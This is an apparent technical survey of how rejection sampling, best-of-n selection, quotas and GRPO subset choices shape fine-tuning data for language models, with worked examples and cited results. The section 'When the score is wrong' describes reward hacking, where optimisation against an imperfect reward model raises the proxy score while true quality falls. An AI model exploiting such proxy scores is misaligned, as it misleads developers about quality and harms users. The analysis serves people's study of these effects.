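A developer who samples n responses to a prompt and keeps every pass gets np examples from it on average. With 16 samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies 14.4 examples and one with a pass rate of 0.1 supplies 1.6. A limit of one example per prompt almost closes this gap. The prompt then supplies an example whenever at least one response passes, which has probability

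1 − (1 − p)^n.

This gives about 1.0 and 0.81 for the same two prompts. The table below extends the comparison to other pass rates and to a limit of four. Its last row gives the average number of samples needed to collect four passes, 4/p.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples if every pass is kept | 14.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Examples with a limit of four | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
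| Examples with a limit of one | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Samples needed for four passes | 4.4 | 8 | 40 | 400 |

A limit does little for prompts with a pass rate of 0.01, because 16 samples rarely contain a pass. Very low and very high pass rates are common in practice. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. If a developer kept every pass, the first group would supply nearly 16 examples per problem and the second almost none.

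#### Keeping one correct response

If a developer keeps one passing response per prompt, either the first to pass or one picked at random, that response is still sampled from the filtered target. Keeping only one changes the balance between prompts but not the target for any of them. Choosing the shortest or highest-scoring passing response would change both. A single response also shows only one approach, which in the running example would be D or E just 12% of the time.

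*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same weight for a related rule, which keeps every correct response but averages over each prompt's correct responses so that each prompt counts once. Sampling fewer responses reduces the weight of prompts that the model rarely solves but doesn't change the target for each prompt. With one sample, the weight is p.

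In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught models simple skills separately, then fine-tuned them on tasks that combined two skills. In each round, they sampled one response per question and kept it if the answer was right. On a task that combined joining letters with finding the next letter of the alphabet, one version of Llama 2-7B improved from 6.5% to 69.6%. Another version, which had learned the separate skills from ordinary reasoning examples, scored 0% before and after fine-tuning. The two versions differed in their earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, but the second version's lack of improvement is what one would expect when there are almost no correct responses to keep.

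#### What the weights optimise

The choice between keeping every pass and giving each prompt equal weight amounts to a choice of objective. Since p is the sum of m(y) over passing responses, its gradient satisfies

∇ log p = ∇p / p = Σ q\*(y) ∇ log m(y).

The right-hand side is the average fine-tuning update over the filtered target. Giving each prompt equal weight therefore raises the average of log p. Keeping every passing response multiplies each prompt's update by p, which raises the average of p instead. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the average of p as the usual objective of reinforcement learning and the average of log p as the maximum-likelihood objective.

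The two objectives weight improvements differently. Raising the pass rate p from 0.1 to 0.2 increases log p as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.9, because both changes double p. The second change increases p itself 4.5 times as much as the first. These results describe the update exactly only while the samples come from the current model, which with a fixed dataset is true only at the first step.

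Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that averaging over the correct responses in a finite pool only approximates log p. Sampling until a fixed number of correct responses appears gives the exact gradient of log p on average. They see no general reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other rescaling, to the plain pass rate. A flexible enough model could reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under any of these objectives, so the weights each objective gives to prompts matter when prompts compete for limited training or model capacity.

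*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) compares the weights that several reinforcement-learning algorithms place on ∇p. Plain REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, uses a weight of 1, and maximum likelihood uses 1/p. GRPO, a widely used method that compares responses to the same prompt, uses 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is large for both very hard and nearly solved prompts. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which weighting is best. In *ANCORA* (2026), early runs with two ways of normalising rewards showed no large or consistent difference in final performance, though these runs weren't designed as a controlled comparison.

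### Giving hard prompts more attempts

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether correcting the balance between prompts improves the trained model. It first examined MetaMathQA, a popular dataset built by filtering sampled solutions. Problems at the hardest of five levels were the largest group in the original training set, MATH, but accounted for only 10.5% of the sampled solutions. MetaMathQA had no new correct solution for 51.1% of these hardest problems.

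Many of these gaps come from too few attempts rather than a lack of ability. The researchers' sampler, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, solved 90% of a set of MATH test problems at least once when it had more than 100 attempts at each. They used it to build two datasets, one with an equal quota and one with a difficulty quota. For the equal quota, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct responses. For the difficulty quota, they collected correct responses in proportion to the sampler's failure rate on each problem, up to 192, with at least one for easy problems. They also limited the number of attempts per problem.

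The researchers compared these with an ordinary filtered dataset of about the same size, 590,000 examples. Scores are averages over six mathematics tests, with one greedy answer per problem:

| Base model | Ordinary filter | Equal quota | Difficulty quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

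Quotas helped every model, but the two stronger models gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems, so new problems would have helped more than new solutions. With the difficulty quota, all four models also scored between 0.6 and 1.4 points lower on GSM8K, the easy grade-school test, than with the ordinary filter.

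In another experiment, guaranteeing one correct response for every easy problem raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points when the datasets were small. Adding one response for each hard problem to an ordinary filtered dataset made little difference on MATH. A model seems to need only one example to retain an easy skill, but several for hard problems. Keeping only one response per prompt therefore corrects the imbalance in the data but gives hard problems fewer examples than the number that helped in this experiment.

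Filling quotas takes many samples because the number of attempts grows as 1/p. For a dataset of 585,000 examples, about five million samples were enough to fill the equal quota for 90% of problems, while the difficulty quota needed more than 15 million. Tong and colleagues filled over 95% of the quotas with about 150 million samples, which took roughly 160 days of computation on one A100 graphics processor. A developer can reuse the resulting dataset for many models, unless the responses must come from the model being trained.

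#### Cheaper schemes and medium difficulty

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) saves compute by resampling only the problems that have no correct response yet. With its example settings, each problem gets two attempts, then ten more if both fail, then 100 more if those fail too. Keeping every correct response gives a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 about 1.9 examples on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 about 3.3. Fairly hard problems therefore get more examples without a quota. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 still has a 32% chance of getting no correct response.

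Other researchers have found that problems of medium difficulty are the most useful. *HS-STaR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the pass rates of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 100 samples per problem and used them to divide the problems into three groups. Training only on the middle group, with pass rates between 12.5% and 87.5%, worked slightly better than training on all the problems. Training only on the easier group or only on the harder group worked much worse. The middle group also gave the best results when the whole sampling budget went to a single group.

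This result conflicts less with *DART-Math* than it may seem to. Xiong and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect responses. Problems of middling difficulty have an advantage there, because a problem that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails produces few such pairs. Fine-tuning on correct responses doesn't require incorrect ones, so a rare correct response to a hard problem is as usable as any other. Xiong and colleagues also kept to a fixed average of eight samples per problem, while Tong and colleagues drew far more for hard problems.

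Results from reinforcement learning suggest keeping some prompts of every difficulty. *DARE* (2026) samples medium-difficulty prompts most often but still includes easy and hard ones, partly to reduce the risk that the model forgets easy skills. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives difficult prompts more attempts and reports gains of about 37 and 39 points on the two hardest groups of training prompts. In the same comparison, another method, DAPO, made the model worse on easy prompts, which the researchers think happened because it tends to discard prompts with high pass rates. This fits the GSM8K result in *DART-Math*, where even one response per easy problem made a clear difference.

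### When the check makes mistakes

So far, a pass has meant that the response is correct. Real checks make two kinds of error. Let a be the share of correct responses that a check accepts, b the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, and c the share of candidates that are correct. The share of kept responses that are correct, known as the precision, is

precision = c·a / [c·a + (1 − c)·b].

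A check that accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones gives 95% precision when half the candidates are correct. When only a tenth are correct, the same check's precision falls to 68%, because there are nine incorrect candidates for every correct one.

The table compares this check with two others. The rates are illustrative.

| Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 |
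|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 99% | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 95% | 25% | 97% | 79% | 30% | 4% |

The check affects precision only through the ratio a/b. The check in the second row rejects half of all correct responses, yet it produces the cleanest data because it accepts so few incorrect ones. A developer who can generate more samples may therefore prefer a strict check. Precision also rises with c, so the same check gives cleaner data once training has raised c.

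The last row could describe a multiple-choice test with four options, where a response with flawed reasoning still has about a 25% chance of choosing the right letter. Here "correct" means that the reasoning is sound, which checking the final answer does not test directly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, but they do not separate the two. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) assumes that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does, and proves that GRPO then makes sound reasoning more likely. Filtering depends on the same condition, because precision exceeds c only when a is greater than b. Even when the condition holds, most of the kept responses can have flawed reasoning, as in the last row.

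#### Uneven errors

Mistakes in the check can also change the proportions among correct responses. If a(y) is the probability that the check accepts response y, the target becomes proportional to m₀(y) · a(y). Correct responses keep their original proportions only if the check accepts all of them equally often. Suppose that every response using approach D is correct, but a grading program misreads D's notation and rejects half of them. D's share of the filtered data then falls from 8.2% to 4.3%. This is especially likely to affect unusual approaches, because developers tend to write and test grading programs on common answer formats.

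#### Quotas and false passes

Giving hard prompts more weight lowers the precision of the combined data, because a larger share of the responses that pass on those prompts are incorrect. Suppose half the candidates for one prompt are correct and a tenth of those for another, and the check accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones. Sampling both prompts equally and keeping every pass gives data that is 89% correct, because most of it comes from the easier prompt. Keeping the same number of passes from each prompt lowers this to 81%.

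The problem is worst when a developer keeps sampling until something passes. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, the same check accepts a response after about 20 attempts on average, and that response is wrong 98% of the time. The developer would record the prompt as a hard problem that the model had finally solved. Similarly, if the reference answer is wrong, correct responses fail and only wrong ones can pass. The prompt then looks very difficult, so a difficulty quota would assign it more examples than most other prompts. Limiting attempts reduces this risk, as does using a stricter check for prompts with low pass rates.

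## What does keeping the highest-scoring responses do?

A reward model can rank passing responses, which a pass/fail filter treats alike. Keeping only the top scorer of n candidates (best-of-n) multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends on its rank and on n. A small n can make good but rare approaches more common. When n is large, almost every kept response comes from the top of the ranking, so the result depends on whether the reward model scores those few responses accurately.

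### The best-of-n target

Write F(y) for the probability that a random response from the original model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and they all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that y is the top scorer:

qₙ(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

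Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula for responses with distinct scores. If each individual response is very unlikely, as with long texts, it simplifies to

qₙ(y) ≈ n · F(y)^(n−1) · m₀(y),

where m₀(y) is the original model's probability of y. Any of the n candidates could be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower.

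The multiplier n · F^(n−1) is near zero for the worst responses and n for the best. With n = 4, responses above the 63rd percentile of scores become more likely and the rest become less likely. This threshold rises to the 83rd percentile with n = 16 and the 94th with n = 64. Because the multiplier never exceeds n, a response with a probability of one in 1,000 can make up at most 1.6% of best-of-16 data, however high its score.

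In the running example, the reward model ranks the approaches D, E, B, A, C from best to worst. The exact formula gives these shares:

| n | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

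Best-of-4 almost eliminates the wrong approach, C, and more than triples the shares of the two rare approaches, D and E. The entropy of the kept responses is close to the original and well above the 1.00 nats left by the pass/fail filter, which kept A dominant. Increasing n further reduces this diversity. E's share peaks at about 14% when n is 11, then falls because larger pools usually contain a D response. By n = 16, A makes up only 0.1% of the data, although it passes the check every time.

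Mild selection preserves variety here because the model's most common approach, A, scores poorly. If A had the highest score, its share would reach 94% at n = 4. The example also assigns the same score to all responses that use the same approach. In practice, scores vary within an approach, so a good response using A would sometimes outscore a poor one using D, and A would disappear more slowly.

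### Distance from the original model

The KL divergence from the best-of-n target to the original model has a simple formula when scores are continuous, meaning that ties never happen. Let u = F(y), which is the response's score percentile written as a fraction. For responses from the original model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For best-of-n winners, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

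KL(qₙ ‖ m₀) = average of [log n + (n − 1) log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound when ties are possible. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The true divergence there never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

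The bound is loose when n is large enough that the best response probably appears more than once in the pool. In the running example, the true divergences are 0.55, 1.69 and 2.61 nats, and they can't exceed log(1/0.07) = 2.66, the divergence from always choosing D. The bound exceeds that maximum at n = 38. It is also well above the true value for a real model, Gemma 9B, even at n of about 20, on prompts with short, predictable answers, such as a question about the capital of France. It is more accurate for long, open-ended responses, where the same text rarely appears twice.

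A low divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee variety. A model that always used A would have no variety and a divergence of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.55 nats for best-of-4, which still uses four approaches.

#### Win rate

The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n winner outscores a fresh response from the original model, with a tie counting as half a win. Imagine drawing n + 1 responses and setting one aside as the opponent. The opponent is the best of them all with probability 1/(n + 1), so without ties the win rate is

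n / (n + 1).

Without ties, the win rate is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that ties can only lower it, and in the running example it is 77%, 92% and 96%. The same reward model is used to select the responses and to judge the comparisons, so a high win rate doesn't show that people would agree.

A developer could instead set a minimum score and sample until a response reaches it. This is a pass/fail filter, so if a fraction w of responses pass, the divergence is again log(1/w), and the win rate is 1 − w/2. An 80% win rate requires w = 0.4, which takes 2.5 samples on average, compared with four for best-of-4. However, the result is further from the original model, with a divergence of 0.92 nats versus 0.64 for best-of-4.

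### Keeping the top k of n

Developers often want several responses per prompt, so they keep the k highest scorers. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, work out how this changes the distribution when there are no ties. Scaled so that the probabilities sum to one, the target is

q(y) = (n/k) · m₀(y) · Σ (n−1 choose j) · F(y)^(n−1−j) · (1 − F(y))^j, with j running from 0 to k − 1.

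The sum is the probability that fewer than k of the other candidates beat y. With k = 1 this is best-of-n, and with k = n the developer keeps every candidate, so the target is the original distribution.

The ratio n/k limits how much any response can gain, but it does not fully determine the target. A developer with 16 candidates could keep the four best, or split them into four groups of four and keep the best of each group:

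| Rule | A | B | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each group of four | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| Four best of 16 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Best of 16 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The first two rules both keep a quarter of the candidates. Selecting from groups of four keeps more As because each group has an 18% chance of containing no response better than A. The full pool of 16 has an 87% chance of containing at least four responses better than A, in which case no A is kept. Grouping is therefore a simple way to make selection less strict without changing how many responses are generated or kept.

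#### A general formula for keep rules

Anil and colleagues place these rules in a common framework called generalised rejection sampling. Each candidate has an acceptance probability that can depend on its score, its rank, its content and the rest of the pool. If a(y) is the average acceptance probability when y is in the pool, then the target satisfies

q\*(y) ∝ m₀(y) · a(y).

For any other distribution q,

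Σ q(y) log a(y) − KL(q ‖ m₀) = constant − KL(q ‖ q\*),

so q\* is the distribution that maximises the left-hand side. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses, which the researchers call GRAFT, therefore pursues a reward of log a(y) with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers impose that penalty without writing it into the loss, simply because all the candidates come from the original model.

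The framework also covers rules that remove duplicates. For molecule generation, Anil and colleagues accept each stable molecule with probability one divided by the number of its copies in the pool, so one of each structure survives. The original RFT similarly kept one solution for each list of equations.

#### Pass/fail scores

If the only scores are pass and fail, most candidates tie. If ties are broken at random, best-of-n keeps a random passing response when the pool contains one. This is the filtered target from the previous section, with a limit of one response per prompt. Keeping the top k works the same way with a limit of k.

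Best-of-n keeps a response even when no candidate passes, so for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, it keeps a wrong response from 18.5% of pools of 16. A developer has to discard those pools to get the same data as a filter that keeps only passing responses.

### The exponential tilt

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Another way to favour high scores takes their size into account:

q_β(y) = m₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

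where r(y) is the score, β controls the strength of selection, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This exponential tilt is the distribution that maximises average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which is the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A smaller β gives a stronger tilt. If one response has the highest score, all the probability moves to it as β approaches zero, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*.

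A developer can sample from the tilt exactly by accepting each candidate with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score. In the running example with β = 0.1, this rule accepts every D, 37% of Es, 14% of Bs and 5% of As. It accepts 14% of all candidates, so each kept response takes about seven samples. The kept responses are 50% D, 24% B, 18% A and 8% E, with almost no C.

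A has the same share as under best-of-4, but D's share is twice as large, because the tilt depends on the size of the gap between D's 0.9 and B's 0.7. If the reward model had scored D at 1.2 instead, the tilt would raise D's share from 50% to 95%, while best-of-n would produce the same data. Ignoring the size of the gap makes best-of-n weaker when scores are nearly equal. If the four correct approaches scored within 0.01 of one another, the tilt would change the odds between them by at most about 10%, but best-of-64 would still almost always keep the top one, even if its lead were noise.

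#### Best-of-n as a tilt on rank

Best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, with log F in place of the score and β equal to 1/(n − 1), because F^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log F). Dai and Du (2026) set out this equivalence in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, and it also appears in earlier work on training models to match best-of-n. Log F changes more among bad responses than among excellent ones. It rises by 0.69 from the 10th percentile to the 20th, but by only 0.11 from the 90th to the 100th. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conjecture that best-of-n is less prone to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning, both because of this and because it uses only the ranking of scores, not their size.

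The equivalence also means that increasing n changes the target. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) contrasts this with methods that fix the target first, where extra computation only makes the samples match it more closely.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* (Gui and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n achieves essentially the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. But many different distributions can come close to that. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with the optimal tilt for three outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The two methods gave clearly different mixes of outcomes but almost the same trade-off between win rate and divergence. A developer therefore can't tell from win rate and divergence alone which approaches survive.

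### When the score is wrong

Reward models only approximate what people want. Selecting more strongly for an imperfect score can keep raising that score while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three responses. The first two have probabilities of 0.49 each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its reward-model score. The reward model scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

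On typical samples this reward model looks useful, because it correctly prefers the better of the two common responses. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following averages:

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.626 | 0.635 |
| True quality | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.762 | 0.537 |

When the pool is small, selection removes the weaker common response and quality rises. Once the pool is large enough to regularly contain the rare bad response, selection starts to keep that response instead. From n = 19 onwards, the selected data is worse than unselected samples, but the reward-model score does not reflect this.

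#### Experiments with a known true score

Measuring this with human judges would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled the data used to train other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then optimised language models against each proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results. The gap between proxy and gold scores followed predictable curves as the optimised model diverged further from the original.

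Both improvement and over-optimisation took more KL divergence from the original model with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Larger language models performed better overall and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. This suggests that staying close to the original model limits over-optimisation only by limiting the amount of optimisation. The gold scores came from another reward model, so these experiments don't show at what n human judges would see quality start to fall.

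#### Whether quality must eventually fall

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the true reward can change direction at most once as n increases in best-of-n sampling. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

The effect of keeping the highest-scoring responses depends on whether the reward model's errors favour those responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern of improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

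The density of winners makes this precise. Let t(u) be the average true quality of responses at score percentile u. Then the average quality of best-of-n data is

∫ t(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

Half the winners come from the top 16% of scores at n = 4, the top 4% at n = 16 and the top 1% at n = 64. Their quality keeps improving with n if t(u) rises all the way to the top, but eventually falls if t(u) declines there. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, such as the 75% that Dong and colleagues reported for theirs, is weak evidence of how t(u) behaves near the top, because the model could rank most pairs correctly and still rank the top 1% badly.

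*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring t(u) on a small audited set of responses and using it to decide when to stop increasing n. This is practical for fine-tuning because one large pool with trusted quality labels is enough to estimate the results for every smaller n. However, the audited set must include enough top-scoring responses, which are scarce in a random sample.

#### Remedies and a dispute about the measure

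*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a reward model whose errors come only from unfamiliar features of the responses. Best-of-n, which would be the best rule if the scores were perfect, can then pick a response because the reward model misjudges one of these features. The paper's remedy is pessimism, which counts uncertainty against a response during selection. This could also penalize good but rare approaches, which mild best-of-n would otherwise promote.

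Some theoretical work had concluded that best-of-n uses its samples poorly and is vulnerable to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this conclusion depends on judging best-of-n by average true reward. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, under minimal conditions on the language model and the reward model. Win rate counts a response as one loss whether it is slightly or catastrophically worse than its opponent, whereas a rare catastrophic response can lower the average reward far more than a slightly worse one. Win rate is therefore better suited to choosing between two acceptable summaries than to judging medical advice.

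### Training a model to match best-of-n

Best-of-n can also run each time a user sends a prompt, but the model must then generate n samples for every answer. Training a model to match the best-of-n target moves this extra sampling into training. The simplest way to do this is to fine-tune on the highest-scoring response from each set of n, which minimises forward KL.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, the highest-scoring response from each pool of n samples, gave a poor balance between high reward and low divergence from the original model. The methods that did better have the same ideal target, so the problem must lie in how training approached it. Fine-tuning learns only from the winner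 in each pool and discards the information in the other scores.

Their alternative, vBoN, minimises reverse KL, so it learns from the model's own responses and estimates of their ranks. It maximises the average of log qₙ(y) − log m(y) over responses y from m, the model in training. The researchers estimated the ranks before training began, using up to a few hundred responses per prompt, and 250 gave almost the same estimates as 600. Increasing n after that requires no further samples, because n is only a number in the formula.

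They trained many models with different strengths of selection and looked for those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other fine-tuned model was better on one measure without being worse on the other. The table gives each method's share of the models on that front:

| Method | Win rate against divergence | Average reward against divergence |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
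| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here with a KL penalty, and DPO is direct preference optimisation, the pairwise method that Xiong and colleagues used. Running best-of-n itself for each prompt still beat all four methods. In a second experiment on summarising Reddit posts, a separate, larger reward model scored the summaries. vBoN beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and about matched it at higher ones.

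#### Combining the two divergences

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND, which minimises a weighted average of forward and reverse KL. The forward part is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, and the reverse part is equivalent to reinforcement learning with log F as the reward. They tested three weightings on news summaries, using a reward model that judged whether the article supported the summary. With n = 8, an equal mix reduced both divergences. Forward KL alone produced summaries at noticeably lower score percentiles, so a model fine-tuned only on winners may be less selective than the best-of-n formula predicts. A practical version of BOND, used to train Google's Gemma models, gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than standard reinforcement learning.

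Gui and colleagues proposed BoNBoN, which combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best response in each pool with training on a comparison between the best and worst. They reported high win rates with little change to other aspects of the responses. In Amini and colleagues' summarisation experiment, however, BoNBoN and DPO were competitive only at low temperatures and fell well behind at higher ones. The evidence so far doesn't settle how well BoNBoN works, because Amini and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own.

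The later *Faster WIND* (2024) speeds up the version of BOND that repeats best-of-n over many rounds. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow et al., 2024) changes the training goal. It assumes that best-of-n will still run after training and optimises the model for that use. Dai and Du explain that such a model needs only one good response among its n attempts, so this training encourages varied attempts. Training a model to match best-of-n in a single attempt doesn't encourage that variety.

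### Keeping the best and the worst

Supervised fine-tuning makes every kept response more likely, so keeping bad ones is harmful. Reinforcement learning can also make responses less likely, which changes the best choice of subset. GRPO, for example, compares each response's score with the average for its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, meaning those that score above the group mean, and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If every response in the group passes a pass/fail check, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

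In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate n responses and train on the m whose scores have the greatest variance. They prove that this subset always consists of the k highest scores and the m − k lowest for some k, because swapping a middling response for one further from the mean never reduces the variance. A program can find this subset by sorting the scores and trying each k. With pass/fail scores, the rule keeps half passes and half failures if there are enough of each.

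Suppose a pool of eight responses in the running example contains four As, two Bs, one C and one D, and the developer wants to keep four. Keeping C, both Bs and D gives the greatest variance. GRPO then assigns an advantage of −1.64 to C, +0.29 to each B and +1.06 to D. Supervised fine-tuning on the same four responses would train the model to use C, the wrong approach, a quarter of the time.

Discarding some responses makes sense because generating them takes fewer resources than training on them. On eight A100 processors, Xu and colleagues could efficiently generate 512 responses per processor, but training on more than 32 per processor exceeded the available memory. In their tests on mathematics and chemistry problems, with models of three to seven billion parameters, max-variance selection reached the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster.

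#### The opposite choice for images

Liu and colleagues found that a subset with less extreme scores worked better for image generation. Their method, DRIFT, generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt. It then keeps the image with the closest set of neighbours, along with those neighbours, which tends to produce a group with similar scores. This is meant to leave out images with unusually high or low scores, which would otherwise pull the model strongly towards one kind of picture.

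An experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a reward model of human preferences compared the concentrated subset of images with a subset chosen for more varied scores. At equal reward, the concentrated subset gave between 9% and 31% more diversity, depending on the measure. At equal diversity, it gave 38% more reward.

Xu and colleagues wanted correct answers as quickly as possible, on problems where a failure clearly shows what to avoid, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted varied images. A reward model may give an image a low score only because of its style, so pushing the image model away from it can remove a legitimate alternative. Liu and colleagues' rule also selects images that resemble one another, so the gain in diversity comes from gentler updates rather than from more varied training examples.

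## When does selecting by reward reduce diversity?

A pass/fail filter keeps correct responses in the proportions in which the model produced them, yet models trained on pass/fail rewards often lose variety. When Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO, its pass@1 rose from 55.3% to 70.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The filtered target contains every correct proof the original model could write, so the variety must disappear during training. The loss would be less surprising with graded scores, because strong selection can leave a narrow target, as best-of-64 does in the running example.

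Most of the evidence comes from online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new responses during training and learns from their rewards. In offline fine-tuning, the developer samples one pool of responses from the original model and trains on a selection from it. Some proposed causes of reduced diversity apply only to online training.

Researchers noticed the loss of variety before pass/fail rewards became common. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback gave less varied responses than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with pass/fail rewards had higher pass@k than their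 base models at small k but lower pass@k at large k.

### Correct responses that the sampler misses

A model can only learn from the correct responses it samples. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified form of training in which sampled correct responses earn a reward of 1 and all other responses, including correct ones that weren't sampled, earn 0. Training then applies an exponential tilt, which multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. Gai, Zeng and colleagues prove that, of two correct responses, the one with the higher original probability is at least as likely to gain probability.

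In the running example, a set of four samples includes approach A 94% of the time, B 68%, D 25% and E 11%. If the tilt is very strong, the model keeps only the correct approaches that appeared in its samples, in their original proportions to one another. E's average share over all possible sets of four samples is 0.7%, compared with 3.5% in the filtered target.

Offline fine-tuning does not have this bias, because it counts each kept response once. E's average share of the kept responses matches its 3.5% share of the target, however small the sample, as it does with random subsets.

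Gai and colleagues also make a second claim, which they call reinforcement bias. When the model knows the reward of every correct response, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before. They argue that this sharpens the distribution, but the mathematics shows otherwise. If every gain is c times the original probability, then

new probability = (1 + c) × original probability,

and the ratio between any two correct responses stays the same. In the running example, filtering adds 0.088 to A and only 0.005 to E, but A remains about 17 times as common as E. Gai and colleagues measure diversity by the sum of squared probabilities of correct responses, divided by the square of their total. Multiplying every probability by 1 + c leaves that measure unchanged too.

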